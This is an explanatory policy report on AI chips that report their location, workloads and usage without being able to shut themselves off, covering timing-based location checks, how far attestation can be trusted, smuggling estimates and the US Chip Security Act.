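# AI Chips That Report but Do Not Enforce: Deterrence, Response Times and Lessons from Arms Control

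## What is a reporting-only chip, and how does it differ from one that can be switched off?

Companies train and run large AI systems on specialised processors called AI chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. A big data centre holds tens of thousands of them. Because the chips are expensive and very hard to make, governments that want some control over AI have often started with the hardware. The United States restricts which countries may buy the most powerful chips, and researchers have outlined treaties under which rival states would limit what they compute. Both policies need a way to find out where the chips are and how people use them.

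A reporting-only chip gives verifiable evidence of its location, its workload or how much its owner has used it, but has no function for restricting its own operation. The alternative is built-in enforcement, which means any chip function that blocks, slows or disables computing when somebody breaks a rule or lacks permission.

Suppose an American firm sells a chip to a data centre in Malaysia on the condition that it stays there. Every day a nearby server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. One day no reply comes, or a server in another country gets a reply too quickly for the chip to still be in Malaysia. If the chip is reporting-only, the only technical consequence is a message to an official. The chip keeps computing at full speed for whoever now has it. The official may telephone the data centre, send an inspector, delay the firm's next export licence, or do nothing.

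American law may soon require something close to a reporting-only chip. House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A June version of the measure, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would let the Commerce Department demand a report whenever a tracking mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, meaning moved to a place or user that its export terms forbid. The report would go to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, which they would need because a power cut, a failed network card or a new firewall setting can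 stop a chip from reporting as easily as a smuggler can.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

The message in the Malaysian case is useful only if the official can tell that it came from the right chip. The usual solution is attestation, in which a statement is signed with a secret key held in the chip. An outsider with the matching public key can then check which device made the statement and what software was running. Somebody who puts a cheap computer in the data centre to answer in the chip's place cannot produce the signature unless they have extracted the key. Location verification, which usually checks where a chip is by timing signals between it and servers at known places, also depends on these signatures, because a fast reply is evidence about a particular chip only if that chip signed it.

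Arms-control specialists have long distinguished gathering evidence from judging whether anyone has broken a rule. Ifft defines their terms in *Witness for the Prosecution*, an article for the Arms Control Association. Monitoring is gathering data relevant to an obligation. Verification is the judgement governments make, at the political level, about whether a party is complying. Enforcement, which may follow, is penalising the violator or forcing it to comply again. Collecting the daily timing record from the Malaysian data centre is monitoring. If an official concludes from that record, and perhaps from shipping papers and an informant, that the customer broke the terms of sale, that is verification, and refusing the next shipment is enforcement.

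Inspectors under arms-control treaties keep to this division quite strictly. Ifft explains that they may record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". The rule makes their visits less confrontational. It also recognises that a sound judgement may need information that a team at one site on one day does not have, from many sources, some of them secret. A chip has much the same limits. Its signature can show that it was running approved software at a certain time, but officials can learn very little from its silence, and they cannot tell from either what the owner meant to do.

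Engineers use the words more loosely, which causes some confusion. In most of the technical literature, "verification" means proving a claim about a chip, and "location verification" is the standard name for what an arms-control official would call monitoring. That name is too common to drop, but otherwise the arms-control sense is more useful because it makes clear that a person has to make a decision between the signal and the penalty.

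### From reporting to rules that the chip applies

Designs differ in how much of that deciding and acting they leave to people. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of the range. It proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can observe everything going in and out. The same hardware could be configured for reporting alone or for several kinds of enforcement.

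| Design | Who decides | Who acts | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | Officials, after seeing the evidence | A government, by means outside the chip | The chip keeps running |
| Operating licence that expires | The authority that issues licences | The authority withholds renewal, and the chip then stops or limits itself | The chip stops or limits itself on the expiry date |
| Remote disablement | Whoever holds the power to send a stop command | The sender, and then the chip on receiving the command | The chip keeps running |
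| Rules the chip applies by itself | Whoever set the rules, in advance | The chip, when someone attempts a forbidden operation | The chip still blocks the operation |

With reporting only, the violator benefits from delay and indecision. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is an example of this kind of system. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia is making the software compulsory for non-US firms that rent out its chips. TechSpot observed that Nvidia could see a chip turn up in a forbidden region but would have no technical means of deactivating it.

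An operating licence is a small signed file that permits a particular chip to work until a certain date. The chip checks the signature and the date, and refuses some or all work without a valid licence. An authority that suspects diversion can therefore restrict the chip simply by withholding the next licence. Petrie and colleagues describe licences that cover general use of the chip and narrower ones that cover only very large training runs. One government could issue the licences, or the chip could require signatures from a majority of several governments. To soften the effect of a lapse, designers could also let the owner run a short list of computations without a licence.

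A licence does not stop a stolen chip immediately, though. If licences last three months (the interval that Petrie and colleagues suggest, as an example, for compulsory firmware updates), a chip stolen the day after renewal runs for almost three months, and one stolen at a random time runs for about six weeks on average. A shorter term reduces this delay, but it also means that a fault or political dispute at the licensing office stops honest customers' chips sooner.

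A remote stop command, which tells a chip to shut down, is in practice weaker than an expiring licence, because the chip's owner controls the cables that run to it and can keep the command from arriving. An owner who disconnects a chip with an expiring licence still needs a new licence and cannot forge one. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues regard the expiring licence as the only reliable form of remote off switch. Against a determined smuggler, a chip with a stop command and no licence behaves much like a reporting-only chip. The command still works on owners who leave the connection open, including most law-abiding owners, for whom it is least needed.

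When the rules are built into the chip, no official has to decide whether to block a computation. The simplest example is a limit on the computation that may go into training one AI model. The second processor keeps a running total and blocks any operation that would exceed the limit. Nobody has to notice the attempt, and there is no violator to punish afterwards. Whoever writes the rule makes the judgement in advance, and a machine must be able to apply it using only what it can observe. This restricts what the rules can cover. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that malicious use often lies in what people do with the results of a computation and not in the computation itself. Whoever sets the rules also gains considerable power over every owner with little effort. A milder variant, the binding commitment,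 lets owners choose whether to lock their chips into a set of rules for a fixed period. They cannot undo the lock, but they can prove to others that it is on.

A chip that measures its distance from a trusted server and sends the result to an official is reporting-only. A chip that takes the same measurement and locks itself when the result is wrong has built-in enforcement. The two may differ by only a few lines of firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. The same distinction applies to protection against tampering. If opening the case wipes the secret key, the chip can no longer sign reports but can still compute, so it is still reporting-only. If opening the case also blows microscopic fuses that ruin the processor, the chip has built-in enforcement.

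A buyer who wants a reporting-only chip therefore has to ask who can change its firmware. If the manufacturer or a foreign government can force an update, they could add an off switch later, and the buyer has only their promise not to. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the most likely way to guarantee that a chip will never make its owner report in would be to configure it for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and to leave out any mechanism for forced updates.

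### Exporters watching buyers, and rivals watching each other

The same chip report can be used for export enforcement, in which a seller's government checks that foreign buyers keep to the terms of sale, or for treaty verification, in which states that distrust each other check that each is keeping an agreement. The two uses differ in who reads the report and what that reader can do about it. Writers on chip monitoring often move between them, and sometimes take evidence that a design suits one as evidence that it suits the other.

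In the export case, one government sets the terms, receives the reports, judges them and punishes violations. Under the Huizenga text, the Commerce Department could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip that the law covers. Any breach would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American statute in the field, which provides for fines, prison terms and the loss of export privileges. The information may come from the seller. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have required export licence holders to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had passed to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

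These penalties are heavy for people whom American courts can reach or who want to keep buying American chips. They matter much less to a laboratory in a forbidden country that already has the hardware and expects no further legal supply. Export enforcement therefore mainly deters middlemen, the resellers and data-centre operators who could let a chip be diverted and who have a business to lose. Huizenga's text applies none of its requirements to chips inside the United States.

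A treaty between rivals could hardly survive on those terms, because each side would have to report as well as receive reports, and no court has authority over both. Ifft writes that in the major bilateral nuclear agreements, the parties set up commissions that met in secret and could discuss classified material, and each government judged the other's compliance. Under treaties with many members, questions of compliance usually go to an executive council or a conference of the member states, which may in some cases refer them to the United Nations. The decisions of these bodies do not bind members the way UN Security Council decisions do.

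Aarne and Petrie describe an agreement in which participating states would equip a significant share of their data-centre AI chips to prove compliance with agreed norms, but not to enforce them. A state that broke the norms, or stopped supplying proof, would have to expect retaliation through other channels, probably including the other states' withdrawal from the agreement. Withdrawing would also hurt those states, because they would lose the protection for which they signed, whereas Washington loses only a customer when it cuts off a dishonest reseller.

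One chip in the wrong country is already an export offence, whereas under a treaty that limits the training of very powerful AI systems, one missing chip is a clerical problem and fifty thousand might be a strategic one. Treaty partners have to worry about hidden capacity, meaning chips that a state never declared or that have dropped out of the reporting system, and reports from declared chips cannot measure that directly. They also have to trust the reporting device. An exporter can rely on a design that only its own engineers have examined, but a rival state would suspect a back door in it. Aarne and Petrie see three ways round this, which a treaty could combine: international experts could review an existing design in detail, the parties could develop a new one together, or, if they trust each other too little for that, each bloc could supply its own overlapping components, so that no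 state has to trust all of them.

### What the choice depends on

Whether a government can do without an off switch depends first on how much reporting deters diversion. Reporting gives a person tempted to divert a chip a reason to hold back only if they expect someone to read the report, believe it and penalize them heavily. If any of those expectations fails, even the best attestation will accurately record the diversion without preventing it.

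Even punishment that is certain may come too late. Breakout time is the time a violator needs, from the first forbidden step, to gain what the rule was meant to prevent. Response time runs from the same step until a countermeasure takes effect, and includes the time needed to detect the step, judge it, decide on a response and make that response work. Suppose a forbidden training run takes ninety days and the chips reveal it on the tenth. Governments then have eighty days to judge, decide and act. If they need a hundred, they can still punish the violator but cannot stop it from getting the result. Built-in enforcement can remove most of that delay, but only for violations that somebody foresaw and could write down as a rule or licence condition.

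Arms-control treaties have usually separated monitoring from enforcement. States have given inspectors cameras, seals and rights of entry, but have kept the power to judge and punish violations. They may have had no alternative, since nobody could build a missile that would not launch in breach of a treaty. Or the separation may have been what made governments willing to let inspectors in. If so, a chip that can switch itself off combines two roles that the older agreements had to keep apart.

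## What can a chip report, and how far can the report be trusted?

If a chip does not enforce rules itself, a government has to rely on what it reports about its location, workload and usage. Location checks are the closest to routine use. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that engineers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip. Methods for proving what a chip computed are still largely at the research stage. All three kinds of report depend on the chip staying in contact, so an operator who wants to cheat can stop them by disconnecting it.

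### Location

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to verifying a chip's location, although it is accurate to a few metres in good conditions. The device calculates its own position from radio signals and reports it, but those signals are easy to fake and may not reach the inside of a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore favours methods based on timing.

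A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old answer. The landmark times the exchange with its own clock, so the chip's owner cannot change how the time is measured.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

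greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds leaves at most 5 milliseconds for the outward journey, which puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark if the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre. Light travels about 1.5 times as fast in a vacuum, so a verifier who wanted a limit that no technology could beat would use a radius of 1,500 km.

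The chip is usually much closer than the limit implied by its reply time, because indirect cable routes, queues at routers and the time the chip takes to sign can only add delay. A 10-millisecond reply may well come from the building next door. Timing can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark but cannot by itself prove that it is far away. If a landmark in Shanghai receives a reply after 60 milliseconds, the chip may be 6,000 km away, or it may be across the street with an owner who is delaying the reply.

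To show that a chip is not in China, an official needs the chip to reply quickly to a landmark somewhere else. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. At fibre speed, a reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 19 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the mainland beyond it, and most chips in Malaysian data centres should easily reply in that time. Seoul is only about 50 km from North Korea, so ruling out North Korea from a landmark there would require a reply within half a millisecond, which leaves almost no time for routers or for signing.

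Several landmarks together can locate a chip more precisely than one, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. An unsigned implementation plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes the steps. The landmarks first time signals among themselves, over known distances, and use the results to draw a curve that turns each delay into a likely maximum distance. Each landmark then pings the chip about twenty times and keeps the fastest result, which congestion has delayed least. The curve gives a much smaller circle than the speed of light would, but the limit is only statistical, because about one pair of landmarks in twenty was further apart than the curve allows. Partly for this reason, the plan flags a chip only when suspicious readings persist over hours or days.

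In the studies that the plan cites, researchers located machines to within about 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and about as accurately in the United States using 450. IAPS gives a wider range, from roughly 10 km to 1,000 km depending on the algorithm and the network. Either level of accuracy is usually enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not to distinguish between data centres in the same city. A chip could therefore pass to another company in that city without any change in the readings.

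Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also judge timing to be the best available method. They asked whether each way of locating a chip was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that only timing and physical inspection met all four criteria, and that in CSET's cost simulations inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did.

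Avellar and Grunewald expect chip manufacturers to set up the landmarks, and exporters or owners to start a check when the Bureau of Industry and Security asks for one. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, stresses that companies, not the government, would hold the location data. This addresses a worry about surveillance, but the first person to judge a strange reading may then work for the firm that sold the chip.

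Timing also does not work until somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. A chip that disappears from a warehouse produces no false reading, because it never makes its first report.

Location also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) argued that a processor in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company, or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The timing would be identical in both cases. The US government has separate rules for this problem. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the Commerce Department issued rules in November to stop buyers from evading export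 restrictions through remote access to data centres in third countries, and that Nvidia will apply them alongside its own location tool. Officials need the cloud company's customer records to learn who rents a chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing each provider has supplied to whom, a measure they class as new and only moderately effective.

### Workloads

For a treaty that limits what states may train, knowing what a chip is running matters much more than knowing where it is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the fullest account of how to check what a chip is running. One method it describes is a workload certificate, which relies on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. When the owner loads a job, they declare whether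 it is training a model or running a finished one, and where in memory the model and the data will sit. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with what the chip does. It then signs a certificate stating, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data.

Someone still has to test whether the declaration is true, and the main proposal is to repeat parts of the work. During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. To have a run checked, the owner hands over the code, the data and all the checkpoints. The verifier picks a checkpoint at random, trains it on the declared data for the declared time, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A match is good evidence that this part of the training happened as declared. The same approach works for a finished model, where the verifier repeats a random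 sample of its answers, and for some programs outside AI, such as physics simulations.

A verifier can save computing by repeating only a random sample of a training run. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the verifier repeats 30 of them, using about 3% of the original computing. If the owner has falsified a tenth of the stretches, the verifier has about a 96% chance of hitting at least one. If only one is false, the chance falls to 3%. Random repetition is therefore good at catching widespread falsification but will probably miss a record that is wrong in one important place. Baker and colleagues propose adding tests that take little computing and that the verifier can apply to every stretch.

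The comparison also has to allow for some error, because the same program can give slightly different results on different hardware. The chips round numbers in a different order, and the differences can grow as training goes on. Somebody will try to hide real discrepancies within the allowed error.

Baker and colleagues explain that a match is not enough either. The verifier needs to know that the declared record leads to the declared result, and also that nobody could have produced the record without doing the work. To rule out such forgeries, they list constraints that an honest run should satisfy. For example, the starting values and the order of the data should be provably random, and each checkpoint should show signs of having memorised the most recent data. Researchers had tested these constraints only to a limited extent by 2025. A random data order is also impossible when the model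 generates its own training data as it goes, as in some forms of reinforcement learning. The declared code could also be dishonest, and Baker and colleagues list reliable tests for that as an open problem.

Checking a declaration can require giving the checker access to secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe repeating the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and that ideally would reveal only whether the declaration was correct. They consider the need for access to code the major drawback, because in some of the futures in which states would want such an agreement, the code would be among the most sensitive information a government holds, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues would use small computing clusters that both parties can physically guard. Nobody has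 yet built one for this purpose between rival states.

Some pieces of this exist. Developers have released a limited version of workload certificates as open-source software, and the UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic in a pilot that used related chip features. But Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could probably circumvent the technical methods until much more research had been done. Work from 2026 gives little reason to revise that judgment. Avellar and Grunewald list ten measures that the United States could put in place within about a year, and re-running workloads is not among them. To check what buyers use chips for, they rely on comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business, and on the audits of cloud providers. Exporters who claim to know what a foreign customer's chips are computing are therefore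 still relying mostly on paperwork.

### Usage logs

A usage log requires less of the chip. It records how long the chip worked and how many operations it carried out, and the chip signs a certificate of the totals. The owner does not have to reveal any code. The main danger is that the owner will withhold some certificates, so designers want a counter that can only go up, stored where the owner cannot edit it. If the counter shows that the chip has signed 412 certificates and the owner produces 411, the verifier knows that one is missing.

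Logs are most useful in bulk, for what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Over ninety days, a data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 21.6 million chip-hours. If the owner's declared jobs add up to 15 million, the remaining 6.6 million need explaining, the equivalent of about 3,000 chips running for the whole period. Those chips may have been idle, which power meters could help to check because idle chips draw much less electricity. The verifier must also know how fast the hardware is. If a state designs its own chips and understates their speed, its declared jobs can appear to account for all the chip-hours while it does extra work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing such chips with known ones, or scanning samples to check the specifications directly.

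A detailed log can also help identify the type of work. When many chips train one model together, they repeatedly pool their results to keep their copies of it identical. Thousands of chips doing this for weeks are probably carrying out one large training run, while thousands working separately look more like a service answering its users. These patterns are not conclusive, because some scientific simulations also require constant exchange between chips, and an owner can disguise what the data represents.

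The log is almost useless for determining a computation's purpose, because training a model to design medicines involves much the same arithmetic as training one to design poisons. Rules based on the quantity of computing avoid this problem by treating a very large run as a sign of a powerful model, regardless of its purpose. Baker and colleagues accept that such a limit may not fully capture what the policy was meant to prevent.

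### The signature under the report

Each of these reports can be trusted only if the key that signs it is secure. Someone who copies the key can forge reports, and a forged report is worse than none because the official sees a device in good standing and has no reason to ask questions.

Current chips offer limited protection against an owner with physical access and plenty of time. Tee and Happel (2026) observe in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that the security features on which Nvidia's attestation depends were not designed to resist advanced physical attacks. Baker and colleagues describe the industry's record as mixed at best. Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' protections several times. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. Manufacturers can correct some faults with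 new firmware, but they can fix a fault in the silicon only by replacing the chip, and there are millions of chips.

Tee and Happel propose a method that doesn't need the key. No two chips are exactly alike when they leave the factory, and a suitable program can measure the differences as a kind of fingerprint. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints before sale, and a landmark would later request one and time the response. In a test on 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, they identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better of two runs. The sample was small, and they have yet to show that fingerprints remain stable with age, transport and changes of temperature. Timing is also difficult because each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of just 1% would be 29 milliseconds, equivalent to 2,900 km in the chip's estimated location.

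How much these weaknesses matter depends on the opponent. A reseller with a few hundred chips to sell has to defeat the protection, keep up the deception for years and risk prison. IAPS thinks that timing checks and a central register of chips would together make large-scale deception impractical for most opponents short of a state. A state that has signed a treaty is a more capable opponent, because it has laboratories, controls the buildings where the chips sit and may even have designed the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, attestation built into AI chips will still have flaws that such a state could exploit. They would supplement it with separate monitoring devices around the chips, interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

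### When a chip goes silent

An opponent who cannot forge a chip's reports can still stop the chip from sending them. IAPS lists missing reports among the warning signs that regulators should look for, along with implausible locations such as the middle of an ocean. But a chip may stop reporting because it is broken, offline, lost or diverted, and regulators cannot tell which from the silence alone.

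A chip may stop reporting because it has broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose 450 a year. If smugglers took another 50, nine out of ten permanently silent chips would be broken rather than stolen. If officials opened a criminal case for each one, most of the cases would involve no crime.

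It is easier to tell why chips have stopped reporting when many stop together than when one does, because breakdowns are spread across a building and across the year, while someone moving chips by lorry would take a whole rack at once. If two hundred chips stop reporting on the same evening, they have probably lost power or left the premises, and it should be clear within a few days which. Requiring owners to give notice when they sell a chip, retire it or take it offline can narrow the possibilities further.

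An official can also ask to see the chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send a chip, chosen by serial number, to a nearby American embassy or similar office. An owner whose chips are in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Officials could request a chip that has stopped reporting, and the owner could still send it if it was broken. Governments could go further and make it an offence for a chip to stop reporting. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and suggest that an agreement could define such a refusal as a procedural breach. The official would then not need to prove where the chip had gone, but honest owners with bad network connections could also be penalised.

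### The missing-chips problem

These remedies work best on a company that one government can punish. A state that wants to build a secret stock of chips can report working chips as lost, a few at a time, with an explanation for each. For example, a state with a million declared chips and a true failure rate of 0.45% a year would lose 4,500 chips annually but could report losing 9,000. The reported rate would still be below 1%, and because failure rates vary with the chips' age, cooling and workload, its treaty partners could not easily dismiss the figure as implausible. In a little over two years, the state would have 10,000 working chips that it had reported as lost.

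The state's partners could insist on inspecting the wrecked chips. That would help a good deal if inspectors could be sure which chip each wreck was. But chips that were stolen or destroyed by fire leave nothing to inspect. The state can also blame a private company or criminals, and outsiders would have to work out whether the government was responsible.

Large discrepancies in chip counts already occur in commercial trade. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites Bloomberg reporting that suggested Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. Counting chips can reveal such a gap, but not where the missing chips went or who knew about it.

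Missing chips with an expiring licence would at least stop working eventually. A reporting-only chip that has left the system keeps computing for years, and its new owner has no reason to connect it to a landmark.

### Hidden capacity

Missing chips may add to an existing undeclared stock, because a state joining an agreement could decline to declare some of its chips. In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and asked which part of the task would fail first. They divided the task into three parts: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go into monitored facilities, and finding undeclared facilities. They then asked what happens to each part as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

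As more owners become able to commit a violation, monitoring known chips becomes more expensive but not much harder. Tracking new chips is also manageable, because few companies can make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need. The search for hidden facilities fails, however, because a small data centre looks like any other building.

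The table combines their description with a rough calculation of what each size of facility could do. The calculation assumes an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its peak. The target of 10^24 operations is the strictest training limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare; the loosest is 10^27.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
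|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small | About 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | About a month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | About ten months |

Satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 MW. The evidence for that figure is a single open study, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say that one study cannot establish the smallest facility anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records also miss small facilities, because a steady load of 0.1 MW does not stand out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

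The threshold therefore matters as much as satellites do for detecting cheating. A cheat would need around 80,000 H100s to reach 10^27 operations within a year, and a facility of that size is hard to hide, but reaching 10^24 in the same time would take only about 80. Better algorithms help the cheat by reducing the computing that a given capability requires, so an agreement would have to lower its threshold to keep up.

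These figures are for owners who don't try to hide. If they do, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, nobody can rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Sales records give a rough ceiling. Of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown parties. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. The sites Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

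Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went into a monitored facility, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That holds if chips cannot leave afterwards. In the regime they envisage, inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips, and cameras watch the halls. A system that relied on the chips' own reports would have to allow for steady losses. If 0.45% of the world's 20.2 million chips failed each year, owners would write off about 90,000, enough to fill nine facilities of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

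Chip reports can still help governments limit how many chips could be hidden. If manufacturers registered every chip as it left the factory, governments could take the total made and subtract the chips still reporting and those verified as destroyed. The remainder would be the most that anyone could be hiding. For chips that are already in use and have never reported, governments would have to reconstruct the number made from sales records.

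## What has the United States learned from tracking exported AI chips?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has never required exported chips to stop working when someone breaks the terms of sale. Officials have to find out that chips have been diverted and punish those responsible. The controls are therefore the first large trial of reporting without a kill switch (a function that shuts a chip down). Until recently, though, nearly all the reports came from people and paperwork, and chips are only now beginning to generate their own.

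### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smugglers have evaded the export controls on a large scale. Tavenner cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026. Faisal reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

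Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, but indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have used these cases to build statistical models of the total. The estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling has gone undetected. Suppose the known schemes moved 45,000 chips. If half of all smuggling is undetected, the total is 90,000, but if 90% is undetected, the total is 450,000. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise used these two percentages in his interview with Tavenner to show how uncertain the estimates are.

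Other records reveal more about the routes than about the total. For *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. These records pointed to purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership structure behind an importer that was already under American scrutiny and had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

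This is far more smuggling than specialists expected when the controls were new. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) estimated that groups linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. It said the number should ideally be in the tens or hundreds, well below what a single AI laboratory needs. The later estimate is equivalent to about 225,000 chips a year, more than twice the top of the 2023 estimate.

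Feldgoise gives two reasons why smuggling is easy. Most AI chips that American companies sell abroad are made outside the United States, so American law enforcement has little chance to intercept them. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them could divert it. Smugglers have also had little reason to fear punishment. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) noted that China's long history of smuggling American technology had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

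### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is Congress's attempt to give officials better information. The June 2026 text, which Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defence bill, would require every exported data-centre AI chip to have a "chip security mechanism". Two of the options for meeting this requirement need nothing from the chip itself. An exporter could rely on regular audits or inventories at the approved site. An American-headquartered company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, could instead give regular assurances that it can account for all the chips, provided it keeps them under continuous and secure control.

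The Commerce Department could also accept timing checks through a trusted landmark server, or any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. These destinations are the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others the department adds. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a trusted American cloud company might only have to give assurances, while a new reseller in Southeast Asia might have to run timing checks.

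The Act would not require built-in enforcement. Nothing in the text, one clause states, directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip refuse to work outside a permitted area. Another clause does the same for location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Neither clause prohibits such requirements, however. The text also preserves the department's other enforcement powers and requires later studies of ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, a phrase broad enough to cover built-in enforcement. The Act would therefore give foreign buyers no guarantee against a future off switch.

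The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law:

| Time after enactment | Step for the Commerce Department |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin assessing possible mechanisms, their costs and their feasibility |
| 210 days | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and start requiring a mechanism |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
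| Up to 2 years after such an assessment | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to |

If the Act became law in December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027, and stronger mechanisms following the first reassessment could start as late as December 2030. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already in foreign data centres would not need a mechanism unless their owners moved or sold them, and smugglers would be unlikely to declare a sale.

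Congress has loosened the bill since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes that version as requiring a mechanism on every high-performance AI chip before export and requiring exporters to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, notes that the 2025 deadlines were shorter and assumes that industry pressure lengthened them. The March text gave the department a year to require mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text keeps the one-year deadline but requires mechanisms only to the extent that they are consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress, which must be technically feasible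 and cost-effective.

The duty to report has changed too. The 2025 version required exporters to report, whereas the June text says the final rule "may" require it. If the department used that power, however, it could require reports in many more cases, since exporters could have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had *not* gone to a forbidden destination, once they had had a reasonable time to check or repair it. A chip that stopped responding would then be reportable, although that alone would hardly have been credible evidence of diversion under the 2025 version.

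Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The June text has the same wording. The department could fix this in its regulations by requiring audits at random times or on very short notice.

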